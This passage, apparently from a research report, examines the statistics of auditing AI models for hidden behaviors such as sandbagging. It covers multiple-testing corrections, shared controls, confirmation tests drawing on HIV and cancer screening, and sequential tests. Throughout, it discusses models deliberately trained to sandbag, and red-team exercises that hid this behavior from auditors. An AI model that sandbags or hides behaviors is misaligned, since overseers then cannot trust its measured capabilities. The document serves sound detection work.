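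These procedures require p-values far smaller than most audits can produce. Ranking a target among n controls cannot give a p-value below 1/(n + 1), so even the 0.001 in the example would require 999 controls. For 700 tests, Bonferroni at 5% requires a p-value of about 0.00007, which takes about 14,000 controls. With 56 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1.8%, which is low enough for Bonferroni with two tests (2.5% each) but not with three (1.7% each).

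Benjamini–Hochberg needs fewer controls, but only if there are many bad models to find. With n controls, m tests and a level of q, it flags either nothing or at least m / (q × (n + 1)) tests. For 20 models, 56 controls and a 10% level, the minimum is four flags. A lone sandbagger among the 20 would not be flagged, however extreme its score, unless several clean models also scored very high. For 700 tests with the same controls and level, the minimum is 123.

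The simplest remedy is to run fewer tests. A team that worries mainly about sandbagging can commit in advance to testing only for that. It can also divide the 5% unequally, with 4% for sandbagging and 1% for the other 13 behaviors together. The family-wise guarantee still holds, and a model that claims sandbagging more often than all 56 controls would get a flag. Alternatively, the team can put the 14 behaviors on a common scale, keep only each model's highest score, and rank it among the controls' highest scores. This reduces 700 tests to 50.

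An auditor can also pool the controls' scores across behaviors. Each of AuditBench's 14 behaviors is absent from 52 of the 56 models, so the benchmark provides 14 × 52 = 728 clean scores, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.0014. The auditor has to standardize the scores for each behavior first, because clean models falsely confess to some behaviors much more often than others. Fourteen scores from one model are less informative than one score from each of 14 models.

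A fitted curve can give arbitrarily small p-values, but at 0.00007 they depend almost entirely on which curve the auditor chooses. To get a p-value that small with 100 answers from each model, a target would have to claim sandbagging in 32% of its answers if clean models are identical, 49% if their scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and 61% under the beta-binomial model with the same assumed variation in true rates. Fifty-six controls are too few to show which of these assumptions is right.

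For a question about a single model, an auditor can produce any number of null scores by shuffling labels. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) look for the kinds of question that Claude Haiku 4.5 most often gets wrong. They label each question by properties such as length, and compare the model's error rates on questions with and without each property. They then shuffle the labels to create "decoys", properties for which any difference in error rate is due to chance. An auditor could use the same method to find which feature of a prompt triggers a hidden behavior.

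To set a threshold, they estimate the false share among the properties that pass it as

(L / K) × D / max(1, R),

where L is the number of real properties, K the number of decoys, and D and R the numbers of decoys and real properties that pass. If no decoy passes, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic when there are few decoys. In simulations with 41 properties, 100 decoys and no real patterns, the method selected at least one false pattern 23% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg at the same nominal 10%. With 1,000 decoys the rate fell to about 10%. Adding 1 to D, as the formula for rank-based p-values does, would prevent much of this. One property that beats all 100 decoys would then have an estimated false share of 41% instead of zero.

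Finally, the team can accept many false flags at first and test the flagged models again. If the second test has a 5% false alarm rate and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, fewer than two of the 35 false flags will remain on average. Repantis and colleagues checked each selected pattern on questions they had set aside, which lowered the 23% to 8.5%. But adding a second test also means missing more real differences. With only 115 to 160 questions in total, the two stages confirmed a real 15-percentage-point difference less than 10% of the time.

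### Ranking many models against the same controls

An audit team normally compares all 50 models with one set of controls. If those controls happen to score low, every target ranks too high and all the p-values are too small. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) traces this problem to Charles Dunnett's 1955 work on comparing several treatments with one control.

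Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) prove in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate when targets share controls. Sharing controls makes the p-values of clean targets rise and fall together, but the procedure tolerates that kind of dependence. The correlation between two clean targets' p-values is also small. With n controls it is 1/(n + 2), or 1.7% for 56 controls. The proof assumes that the clean targets are independent of one another and of the controls.

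*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) relies on a similar result to identify documents that a language model saw in training. It ranks the suspect documents against one calibration set and applies Benjamini–Hochberg. The guarantee requires that the calibration documents be interchangeable with the suspect documents the model never saw. In an audit of models, the controls would likewise have to resemble the clean targets.

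However, the guarantee holds only on average over all the control sets a team might have drawn, and a team has only one. With 56 controls, a rule that flags p-values up to 5% has an average false alarm rate of 3.5%. According to a formula from Bates and colleagues, the actual rate will be above 5% for about 22% of control sets, and above 8% for about one in 20. A team with an unlucky set will have the higher false alarm rate on every model it audits with that set.

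Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of control sets. With 1,000 controls, their simplest version raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.1% to 0.46%. With 56 controls, the minimum rises from 1.8% to 7.9%, which is too high to flag anything at the 5% level, so a team that wants this assurance needs more controls.

Shared controls raise the false alarm rate of Fisher's method when an auditor uses it across models to test whether any model in a batch is bad. Every model is compared with the same controls, so the shared error adds up instead of canceling out. With 50 targets and 56 controls, the large-sample formula of Bates and colleagues gives a false alarm rate of about 12% for a test meant to have a rate of 5%.

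### Stronger protection against dependence

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate under a certain form of positive dependence. Roughly, the condition is that a high p-value for one clean model never makes high p-values in the other tests less likely.

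Testing one model for several behaviors can break this condition. Shenoy and colleagues trained the introspection adapter to report one behavior per model, so an answer that claims sandbagging probably doesn't mention flattery. A model with unusually many claims of one behavior will therefore tend to have fewer claims of the others. Unrestricted dependence among the tests can raise the false discovery rate by a factor of up to about the logarithm of the number of tests, according to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025).

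The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction protects against the worst-case dependence between tests by dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. The divisor is 3.6 for 20 tests and 7.1 for 700. In the example with 20 models, the corrected procedure at 10% flags one model instead of four. Bonferroni at 5% also flags one. The correction is stricter than necessary if the dependence is mild, so it is often better to reduce each model's results to a single p-value before applying Benjamini–Hochberg.

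*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) proposes e-BH, which provides the same protection using e-values. For m tests at level q, e-BH finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m / (k × q), and flags the k tests with the largest e-values. With 20 models and a 10% level, flagging only one model requires an e-value of at least 200, while flagging four requires e-values of at least 50 each. If the likelihood ratios from the adapter's assumed curves serve as e-values, these thresholds correspond to claims of sandbagging in 48% and 42% of answers.

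If the procedure raises R flags, each flagged test has an e-value of at least m / (R × q). Each false flag adds 1/R to the false share, and 1/R is at most q/m times that test's e-value. The false share is therefore at most q/m times the sum of the e-values of all the clean tests. There are at most m clean tests, and each one's e-value averages at most 1, so the average false share is at most q. As with averaging e-values, this proof does not require the tests to be independent.

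Wang and Ramdas concede that e-BH will typically be less sensitive than Benjamini–Hochberg if the e-values have to be converted from p-values. With the conversion 1 / (2√p), the smallest p-value in the example becomes an e-value of 16, and e-BH flags nothing. The method is more useful when the evidence is already a likelihood ratio or accumulates over several rounds.

### When an agent chooses what to test

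Auditing agents invent hypotheses as they go, so nobody knows in advance how many tests they will run. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how often such agents report patterns that aren't there. They had agents look for patterns in the output of text and image models, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. They then tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries.

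Agents that relied on their own judgment, including an investigator agent based on AuditBench's, had false discovery rates of 40% to 95%. The researchers then let the agents look for patterns in only half of the queries, tested those patterns on the other half, and applied e-BH to the results. This brought the false discovery rate close to the 10% target, but the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries on average.

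Some of this loss occurs because e-BH needs a limit on the number of hypotheses before the search begins. If the limit is 100 but the agent tests only 20, every threshold is five times as high as necessary. Madras and colleagues therefore developed DISCO, which sets the threshold by the number of hypotheses actually tested. In the standard version, the agent that chooses what to test next sees only a rough band for each hypothesis's e-value, not the target's answers. This is meant to keep the number of hypotheses tested from depending on chance details of the evidence. Testing of each hypothesis stops after three rounds, or sooner if its e-value reaches 50. DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee.

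These are claims about a single model's habits, such as how often it draws orange cats, so an agent can always strengthen the evidence by asking the model for more output. More output wouldn't help an auditor who has to show that a model is unusual compared with clean models.

### Selections that nobody counts

Corrections for multiple testing work only if the auditor counts every test, and many choices during an audit don't look like tests. The ten guesses that AuditBench allows its investigator are one example. If each guess about a clean model had a 2% chance of naming a particular behavior, at least one of ten independent guesses would name it about 18% of the time.

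The remedy is to apply the same selection to the control models. Sheshadri and colleagues could do this with runs they already have. For each behavior, a judge would check how often the investigator's ten guesses include that behavior when the model is one of the 52 without it. At 16 runs per model, this gives 832 runs for each combination of behavior and tools. If the investigator names Russian interests in 15% of these runs, naming them once for a new model is weak evidence that the model has that behavior.

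Prasanna and colleagues applied the same selection to their benign imitator as to the others, but their main comparison is asymmetric because they measured each original model once and compared its rate with the highest rate among its imitator's saved versions.

If an imitator confessed exactly as often as the original throughout its training, some of its measured confession rates would still be higher than the original's by chance. The rough calculation in the table assumes 200 independent answers for each of 35 saved versions.

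| System prompt | Original model's average rate | Expected best of 35 if nothing changed | Imitators' average best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the fictional assistant only | 4% | about 7% | 16% |
| Asks for honesty | 7% | about 11% | 40% |
| Forbids denial of a goal | 22% | about 28% | 65% |

Selection explains only a small part of the increase, so the conclusion that imitators confess more often still holds. It would be in doubt if the imitators' rate were 10% instead of 16%.

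Choosing prompts after seeing the results causes the same problem. Suppose an auditor tries 20 equally good sets of prompts on a clean target whose true rate of sandbagging claims is 15.8%, collects 100 answers for each set, and keeps the set with the highest rate. That rate will be about 23% on average. The auditor has to run all 20 sets on each control and keep each control's highest rate, because controls tested with only the winning set will still average 15.8%. Similarly, an auditor who tries three judge models and reports the most damning result should use all three on every control and keep the most damning result for each.

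The 33.0% for Cedar and Oak also depends on two choices that Shenoy and colleagues made after seeing results, the permissive score and the seven-category adapter. They applied the same score to the controls, which accounts for the first choice reasonably well. They could account for the second by running both adapters on each control and keeping the higher rate. Nobody has published that comparison, but the baseline might hardly change, because the adapter they set aside was not trained on sandbagging and probably produces fewer claims of it for every model.

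An auditor can repeat a selection on the controls only with a record of everything tried. If someone rewrote prompts by intuition while reading the target's answers, the auditor can't repeat the selection exactly and should instead keep the final prompts unchanged and collect new answers to them.

### Families of related models

Many of the 50 models in a survey may be fine-tunes of the same few base models. If something about a base model makes a tool report sandbagging, the tool will probably report it for the whole family. Suppose that 50 clean models belong to five families of ten, and that all the models in a family always get the same result. At a 5% false alarm rate, the average number of false flags is 2.5, the same as for independent models. But the survey will have no false flags 77% of the time, compared with 8% for independent models, and any false flags will come in groups of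 ten.

The false discovery rate is an average, so it hides this difference. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) describes an alternative called the false discovery exceedance, the probability that the share of discoveries that are false ever rises above a chosen limit. Robertson and colleagues consider it most useful when there are few tests or the tests are strongly correlated, and both may be true in a survey of related models.

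It is simpler to treat each family as one unit. The auditor first tests whether the family as a whole stands out, then looks for differences among its members. Ten flags in one family count as one finding, which may be a real behavior inherited from the base model or a quirk that makes the tool raise false alarms. Benign fine-tunes of the same base model can help the auditor tell which it is. Using controls from a different base model is a more serious problem than correlation, because a clean target is then no longer equally likely to have any rank, which makes the p-value wrong.

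### Models that arrive one after another

Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the p-values at once, but companies release models throughout the year and can't wait for later results. Repeating the procedure whenever a new model arrives could reverse earlier decisions. Online procedures avoid this by setting each test's significance level using only earlier results.

The simplest method, alpha-spending, divides a fixed error budget among all future tests, so the significance levels shrink toward zero. In alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008, each test uses part of the budget and each flag restores some, because a larger total number of flags allows more false ones at the same false discovery rate.

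LORD++ is a later version of this idea and the closest online equivalent of Benjamini–Hochberg. It uses a fixed schedule of shares γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on, which add up to 1. If the procedure raised its flags at tests τ₁, τ₂ and so on, the level for test t is

w₀γₜ + (q − w₀)γ₍ₜ₋τ₁₎ + q × (γ₍ₜ₋τ₂₎ + γ₍ₜ₋τ₃₎ + …),

where w₀ is the starting budget and only earlier flags count. With q = 10%, w₀ = 5% and shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, the first three models are tested at levels of 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. If the third model gets a flag, the level for the fourth rises to 2.75%. Otherwise it falls to 0.25%.

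With 56 controls, no p-value can be below 1.8%. Under this schedule, the auditor could flag the first model, but if that model passed, the auditor could not flag any later one.

SAFFRON makes better use of the error budget by estimating how many of the tested hypotheses are true effects, and ADDIS also ignores very large p-values. In simulations by Robertson and colleagues, SAFFRON found more true effects than LORD++ when these made up more than about 5% of the tests. When true effects were very rare, even LORD++ had little advantage over alpha-spending, because it seldom made the discoveries that let it loosen later thresholds. Corrections matter most when true effects are this rare. With 1% true effects, uncorrected testing at the 5% level had a false discovery rate of 65%.

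The standard guarantees also assume independent p-values. Robertson and colleagues note that long-running clinical trials break this assumption by comparing each new treatment with the same control patients. An audit team that reuses its controls breaks it too. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends the guarantees to positive dependence among tests close together in time. A team that regularly replaces its controls would come closer to meeting that condition.

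Online procedures therefore suit a stream of easily run tests with frequent discoveries better than occasional audits of major releases. They would also make the verdict on one developer's model depend on whether earlier models, perhaps from other companies, had been flagged. For release decisions, a fixed family-wise error rate for each model is easier to justify. A team that surveys many smaller models can group them into quarterly batches and apply Benjamini–Hochberg to each.

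### The Bayesian alternative

Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima argued in 2012 that researchers who use hierarchical models usually don't need to correct for multiple comparisons. These models use partial pooling, as the beta-binomial model does. In the simplest version,

adjusted rate = average + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (measured rate − average),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true rates and σ is the sampling error. For a measured rate of 33.0%, an average of 15.8% and a sampling error of 3.65 points, the adjusted rate is 30.0% if τ is 8 points and 19.8% if τ is 2. When models hardly differ, the adjustment removes most of the extreme results that a correction would have had to guard against.

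This protects against mistaking sampling error for a real difference between models. But clean models may really differ in how often they claim sandbagging, so an auditor can't tell from an adjusted rate of 30% whether a model sandbags. To judge that, the auditor needs separate curves for clean and sandbagging models, and an estimate of the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, a score with a likelihood ratio of 6.8 gives a 6% chance of sandbagging, whether the auditor tested one model or 700. No correction for the number of tests seems necessary, because the auditor already needs strong evidence when the prevalence is low. The best threshold for one model also doesn't depend on how many others the team audits, if each missed sandbagger and each false alarm does a fixed amount of harm.

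However, the calculation is only as reliable as its inputs. The same score gives a probability of 0.7% at a prevalence of 0.1%, and 43% at a prevalence of 10%. An auditor can estimate the prevalence from the batch, but this brings back a correction for the number of tests. James Scott and James Berger showed in 2010, for the related problem of choosing variables in a regression, that a Bayesian analysis adjusts for the number of candidates only when it estimates from the data how many of them matter. Suppose one model stands out with a likelihood ratio of 99. If it is one of 20, a prevalence estimate of 1 in 20 gives an 84% chance that it sandbags. If it is one of 700, an estimate of 1 in 700 gives 12%. Both prevalence estimates are very unreliable, though, because each is based on a single striking result.

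The clean models' curve causes more trouble, because an auditor with few or no known sandbaggers in the batch can't tell whether a high score comes from a sandbagger or an unusual clean model. If the real distribution has a longer tail than the assumed one, the analysis will classify clean models as sandbaggers with high confidence. A Bayesian analysis also doesn't automatically account for hidden selection. An auditor who enters the best of 35 measurements as if it were the only one will get too high a probability of sandbagging.

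For a single release decision, the Bayesian calculation is still more useful, because it combines the evidence with the prevalence and the harm each kind of error would do. The auditor should also run the whole calculation on the control models and count how many it would flag. For a survey, an auditor can combine the two approaches. Bayes factors (Bayesian likelihood ratios) can serve as e-values, as Wang and Ramdas point out, so an auditor who trusts the clean models' curve can apply e-BH to the Bayes factors and control the false discovery rate without estimating the prevalence.

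## Confirming a flag with a second test

When a hidden behavior is rare, most flags are false alarms, even if the tool is fairly good. Suppose that 1% of audited models have the behavior, and that a screening test flags 80% of those models and 5% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have the behavior and 9,900 are clean, so the test raises 80 correct flags and 495 false ones. Only 80 of the 575 flagged models, or 14%, have the behavior. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV):

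PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate].

The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged models that are clean. Here it is 9,405 of 9,425, or 99.8%, which is only slightly higher than the 99% of all models that are clean.

### How shared errors weaken a confirmation

The auditor can run a confirming test on the 575 flagged models. With 90% sensitivity, it flags 72 of the 80 models that have the behavior. If it also has a 1% false alarm rate and errs independently of the screening test, it flags about 5 of the 495 clean models. The PPV rises to 72 / 77, or 94%.

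Now suppose that 30% of the false alarms recur, because a harmless trait such as odd phrasing sets off both tests. The confirming test then flags about 148 of the 495 clean models, and the PPV is only 72 / 220, or 33%. (For this to happen, the confirming test has to flag at least 1.5% of all clean models. With an overall rate of exactly 1%, at most 20% of the false alarms could recur, but even that would lower the PPV to 42%.)

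A positive confirming test multiplies the odds of the behavior by its sensitivity divided by the share of false alarms that recur. This factor is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 if the errors are independent and 0.90 / 0.30 = 3 if 30% recur. The table shows the PPV at other prevalences.

| Prevalence | Screening test alone | Confirmed, independent errors | Confirmed, 30% of false alarms recur |
|---|---|---|---|
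| 0.1% | 1.6% | 59% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 14% | 94% | 33% |
| 10% | 64% | 99% | 84% |

An auditor should therefore choose a confirming test that fails for different reasons than the screening test does, even if another test has a slightly lower false alarm rate on ordinary clean models.

Measuring the recurrence rate takes many false alarms. With 56 controls and a 5% false alarm rate, an auditor would have about three. If none of the three recurred, the true recurrence rate could still be as high as 63%. Showing that it is below 10% would take 29 false alarms with no recurrence, which would require about 580 controls. A team with fewer controls can build benign models odd enough to set off the screening test, as the UK red team did with Baobab, and run the confirming test on those.

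Each test also misses some of the models that have the behavior. In the example, the screening test misses 20 of the 100 and the confirming test misses 8 more, so their combined sensitivity is 72%. A third test with 90% sensitivity would reduce this to 65%. The loss is smaller if the models that the screening test catches are also easy for the later tests to catch.

A good confirming test removes most false alarms, so the auditor can make up for some of this loss with a more lenient screening threshold. If the screening test flagged 90% of models with the behavior and 15% of clean ones, the two stages would find 81 models with the behavior instead of 72. With independent errors, the PPV would still be 85%, but the auditor would have to run the confirming test on 1,575 models instead of 575.

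### How HIV programs choose their tests

The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends that countries diagnose HIV only after three different tests in a row are reactive. Many countries used to require two. WHO (2019) advised them to change and set a target of at least 99% for the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive diagnoses that are correct. Suppose two independent tests each detect 99% of infections, with false alarm rates of 2% and 1%. The PPV is 99.6% if 5% of the people tested have HIV, but falls to 98.0% if only 1% do. WHO notes in a later brief that fewer than 5% of people now test positive in most testing services.

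The third test adds little to the cost of a program. ICAP (2024), a health center at Columbia University, explains in its answers to questions about the guidelines that most of the money goes to the first test, because few people test positive and need the others. An audit team can likewise use a confirming test that takes a week per model if only a few models need it.

WHO's calculations assumed that the tests did not share false alarms. Kosack, Shanks and colleagues (2017), in *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines*, checked this assumption with eight rapid tests on samples from six African clinics. The usual first test, Determine, gave false positives on 124 of 1,474 HIV-negative samples. Vikia was wrong on 4% of all the negative samples but on 37% of those 124. Stat-Pak was wrong on 0.7% of all the negative samples and on 5% of the 124. The samples included an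 unusually large share of unclear cases, so these rates are higher than a clinic would normally see.

Shared errors made diagnoses less reliable. At the clinic in Guinea, each test had a false alarm rate of 1% or less, but Determine followed by Vikia had a PPV of 98.3%, below the target. Across the six sites, PPVs ranged from 75.8% to 100% for sequences that required two reactive tests and from 98.7% to 100% for those that required three. The order of tests also mattered at the two sites with the least reliable tests, because a second reaction was enough for a diagnosis. Only sequences with Stat-Pak second came close to the target there.

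Shared errors also vary by country. *Heterogeneity of false reactivity profiles of HIV assays* (Accrombessi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed studies in which 14 countries ran candidate tests on the same HIV-negative samples. In nine countries, at least two tests reacted to the same sample. Three pairs of tests shared false alarms in Mali but not in Zambia. Eleven of the 12 countries that already used rapid tests changed at least one product afterwards. An audit team should likewise measure shared errors on its own controls, since results from another base model may not apply.

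Some HIV testing programs use a third test as a tie-breaker when the first two disagree, which WHO has never recommended. *False Positive HIV Diagnoses in Resource Limited Settings* explains that antibodies that react to the wrong target do so unpredictably, so the tie-breaker's result is decided by chance. WHO's procedure instead allows the result to be reported as inconclusive and the person to be retested 14 days later. Model audits need a similar "inconclusive" category for cases where the second test neither supports the flag nor explains it away.

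### Mammograms and blood tests for many cancers

In breast cancer screening, the confirming tests use different evidence from the screening test. A radiologist who sees something suspicious on a mammogram recalls the woman for more images, and a doctor may then take a biopsy, which shows the cells themselves. Lehman and colleagues reported in 2017 that US radiologists recalled 11.6% of women. About 4.4% of those recalled had cancer, compared with 28.6% of those who then had a biopsy.

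How often women are called back after a mammogram depends heavily on the threshold for recall. *Breast cancer survivors' risk of interval cancers and false positive results* (2020) reports that in one organized screening program, 2.7% of women without earlier breast cancer had a false positive at their first screening and 1.6% at later ones. Even a modest rate adds up over yearly screenings. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about half of US women who have annual mammograms for ten years will get at least one false positive. A company that audits every new version of a model will accumulate false alarms in the same way.

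Galleri, a blood test made by GRAIL, looks for signs of many cancers at once. The NHS-Galleri trial offered it three times, a year apart, to half of about 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 in England. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports that 937 of 1,801 positive results led to a cancer diagnosis within a year, a PPV of 52%. The test detected only 31% of the cancers diagnosed in that time, far below the 80% sensitivity assumed above, but its false alarm rate was 0.45% instead of 5%. The NPV of 98.9% is hardly informative, because 98.5% of all participants had no cancer diagnosis in that time.

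The PPV fell from 58% in the first round to 50% in the second and 46% in the third. The share of participants diagnosed with cancer stayed near 1.5%, but the test's sensitivity fell from 37% to 27%. Neal and colleagues expected this, because the first round picks up cancers that have built up undetected. Auditors who run the same tool on each new version of a model should also expect it to find less once developers have fixed the behaviors it detects well.

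Each positive result came with one or two predicted locations for the cancer, so doctors knew where to look. For 92.5% of the cancers found, a prediction was correct. Most of the introspection adapter's reports on Cedar and Oak also named a topic and a password, but these details came from its training set, so they were a poor guide to where to look.

Repeating the blood test would not have removed every false alarm. *Multi-cancer early detection utilizing blood-based genomics* reports that at one hospital in an earlier study, 6 of 15 false positives were in people with a blood condition that can precede leukemia. If the condition caused those results, a second blood test would probably be positive too, but a scan of the predicted organ would not.

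A failed confirmation doesn't always mean the flag was wrong. Of the 303 people with a false positive in the first round, 54 (18%) were diagnosed with cancer in the next two rounds, compared with about 3% of participants generally. In 44 of the 54, the cancer was in a location the first test had predicted. An audit team should keep a record of unconfirmed flags and look at those models again when it has better tools.

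False positives do harm even when later tests correct them. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), the main report on the NHS-Galleri screening trial, found slightly more adverse events among people who had the test, mostly because of anxiety after a positive result. *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial* estimates that screening everyone aged 50 to 77 in England would produce about 100,000 false positives a year. This is less than 4% of current urgent cancer referrals, but other patients may have to wait longer. A May 2026 study by Mann and colleagues, as described by the medical information service epocrates, found modest diagnostic delays associated with the trial. In an audit, the equivalent harms are delayed releases and less time to examine other models.

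A good PPV also doesn't guarantee that acting on flags improves outcomes. The trial failed in its main aim of reducing diagnoses of stage III and IV cancer, with a rate 1.03 times that of the control group (95% interval 0.92 to 1.14). For stage IV alone the ratio was 0.86 (0.74 to 1.00), which Sasieni and colleagues consider promising but did not formally test. The editorial published with the results gave "an unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test is ready for population-wide screening (quoted in Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Grail multicancer early detection test*).

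### What to do after an audit flag

An auditor can follow up a flag in three main ways, which rule out different innocent explanations.

| Follow-up | What it can rule out | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Same tool, new prompts | Luck, or a quirk of the original prompts | A harmless trait that sets off the tool |
| A different kind of tool | A trait that affects only the original tool | A trait that affects both tools |
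| A direct test of the suspected behavior | A false report with no matching behavior | An innocent cause of the same behavior |

New prompts are usually the easiest follow-up to try, so they should come first. If the high score disappears, the auditor can skip the other follow-ups. A score that stays high shows only that the tool reliably scores this model high.

Shenoy and colleagues also trained a version of the introspection adapter to answer yes/no questions about whether a model has a named behavior, and its accuracy was over 90%. If that meant 90% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate, and its errors were independent of those in the first test, a yes would raise a 14% chance that the model has the behavior to 59%. But an adapter that falsely reports a behavior in response to an open question may well answer yes when asked about it directly. The yes/no question is therefore better for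 narrowing down a hypothesis than for confirming it.

A direct test for sandbagging is to train the model on one correct answer and check whether it improves on other questions, as Cedar did. A single example can't teach a model a whole subject, so a large gain suggests that the model already had the ability. This test doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself, so it should fail for different reasons than the adapter does.

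A small gain is weak evidence, because a training example can also teach a model the expected answer format. The benign Baobab gained 10 points, compared with about 35 for Oak. With 200 independent questions before training and 200 after, the measured gain also has a standard error of up to 5 points from sampling alone. The auditor should therefore train several benign models in the same way and check whether the target gains more than any of them. The training also has to cover the test on which the model sandbags, or the auditor will miss the sandbagging, as the blue team did with Oak.

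### Why confirmation needs new data

The answers that led to a flag can't also confirm it, because the auditor picked the model for its high score on those answers. Suppose 50 clean models all have a true rate of 15.8% and each gives 100 answers. The highest measured rate will be about 24% on average. If the auditor collects another 100 answers from that model, the new rate will average 15.8%.

Pooling the old and new answers would give about 20%, which is 1.6 standard errors above the true rate, so a clean model would still look suspicious. Relabeling the original answers with a better judge model has the same problem. It can correct the first judge's mistakes, but if the audited model happened to claim sandbagging unusually often, those claims are still in the data.

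Collecting new answers to the original questions is better than reusing the old answers, but the model may have scored high only because of those particular questions. The safest approach is to write new questions without looking at how the target answered the old ones, then fix the judge, score and threshold before collecting any answers. If the auditor has a limited supply of questions, they can reserve half for confirmation from the start. This makes the first search less sensitive, as it did when Madras and colleagues split their queries between finding patterns and testing them.

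Testing a flagged model on new data removes the effect of luck, but not real differences between clean models. If the 50 models' true rates had a standard deviation of 8 points, the highest measured rate would average about 36%. The same model's rate on new answers would still be about 32%, so the second test would confirm the flag even though the model was clean.

### Wald's sequential test

An auditor who repeatedly checks an ordinary significance test while collecting new answers, and stops as soon as the result is significant, will get too many false alarms. Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that a test with a 5% false alarm rate when checked once has a 19% rate when checked after each of ten equal batches of data, and a 32% rate with 50 batches.

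The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem during the Second World War with the sequential probability ratio test, which he developed for inspecting military supplies. The auditor chooses two rates to distinguish, here 15.8% and 33.0%, and keeps a running total of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Each answer that claims sandbagging adds

ln(0.330 / 0.158) = 0.74,

and each answer that doesn't adds

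ln(0.670 / 0.842) = −0.23.

The limits depend on the acceptable error rates. If the auditor accepts a 1% chance of choosing the higher rate when the lower is true, and a 10% chance of the reverse, sampling stops when the total reaches

ln(0.90 / 0.01) = 4.50 or ln(0.10 / 0.99) = −2.29.

The auditor concludes that the rate is 33.0% if the test reaches its upper limit, and 15.8% if it reaches its lower limit. The test would reach the upper limit if the first seven answers all claimed sandbagging, and the lower limit if none of the first eleven did.

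The average number of answers is the average final total divided by the average change per answer. If the true rate is 33.0%, the total changes by 0.33 × 0.74 − 0.67 × 0.23, or about 0.090, per answer. It ends at 4.50 in 90% of cases and at −2.29 in the other 10%, so the average is

(0.90 × 4.50 − 0.10 × 2.29) / 0.090 ≈ 42 answers.

If the true rate is 15.8%, the test needs about 29 answers on average. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates would need about 71 in either case. Wald's formulas are slightly approximate because the total usually passes a limit instead of landing exactly on it.

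The target's true rate may be neither of the two that the auditor chose.

| Target's true rate | Chance of concluding 33.0% | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 15.8% | 1% | 29 |
| 20% | 9% | 47 |
| 25% | 46% | 63 |
| 33.0% | 90% | 42 |

At 25%, the conclusion is little better than chance, so the auditor should also report the measured rate. The calculation assumes independent answers, which requires a new question each time. Repeating questions will make the test stop too early and produce more errors than planned.

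### E-processes and open-ended sampling

Wald's test requires the auditor to continue until the total reaches a limit. An e-process is an e-value that the auditor updates after every answer, and it stays valid no matter when the auditor stops.

The simplest version starts at 1 and multiplies by the same likelihood ratios as Wald's test, about 2.09 for each claim of sandbagging and 0.80 for each answer without one. If the true rate is 15.8%, the average multiplier is 0.158 × 2.09 + 0.842 × 0.80 = 1. The running product then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. If the gambler plans to stop at $100, the average final amount can't exceed $1, so the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1 in 100. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939.

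For example, if 13 of the first 40 answers claim sandbagging, the e-process is at about 30. The auditor can stop and report that e-value, or a colleague can collect more answers the next week. If 5 of the next 15 answers claim sandbagging, the e-process rises to about 122, which passes the limit of 100 for a 1% error rate. If the true rate is 33.0%, reaching 100 takes about 51 answers on average, slightly more than with Wald's test.

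The bets work best when the auditor guesses the target's rate correctly. If the true rate is 25%, bets designed for 33.0% need about 360 answers on average to reach 100, compared with 165 for bets designed for 25%. At a true rate below about 24%, bets designed for 33.0% lose money in the long run, so they will usually miss the difference. The auditor can avoid this by using the answers so far to set each bet. The guarantee still holds because the auditor sets each bet before seeing the next answer.

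The controls' 15.8% is also only an estimate. To avoid relying on it, the auditor can put each new question to both the target and a randomly chosen control, and count only the questions on which exactly one of them claims sandbagging. If the target's rate equals the controls' average, that claim is equally likely to come from either model. For each counted question, the auditor multiplies the e-process by about 1.45 if the target made the claim and by about 0.55 if the control did. At rates of 33.0% and 15.8%, the e-process reaches 100 after asking about 115 questions on average.

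Researchers have already used these methods to audit AI systems. Chugg and colleagues (2023) monitored whether a deployed model treats two groups of people differently, using an e-process that an auditor can check after every new case. Richter and colleagues (2024) compared a language model's outputs with those of an earlier version to detect changes in behavior such as toxicity, and needed only hundreds of examples to find meaningful changes. DISCO also uses one of these methods to decide when to stop testing a hypothesis.

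### A confirmed rate can still be innocent

Wald's test and e-processes can show that a target claims sandbagging more often than the average control, but not that a clean model wouldn't do the same. If clean models' true rates follow the beta distribution assumed earlier, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, Wald's test would accept the 33.0% rate for about 13% of them. The 1% error rate applies only to models whose true rate is exactly 15.8%.

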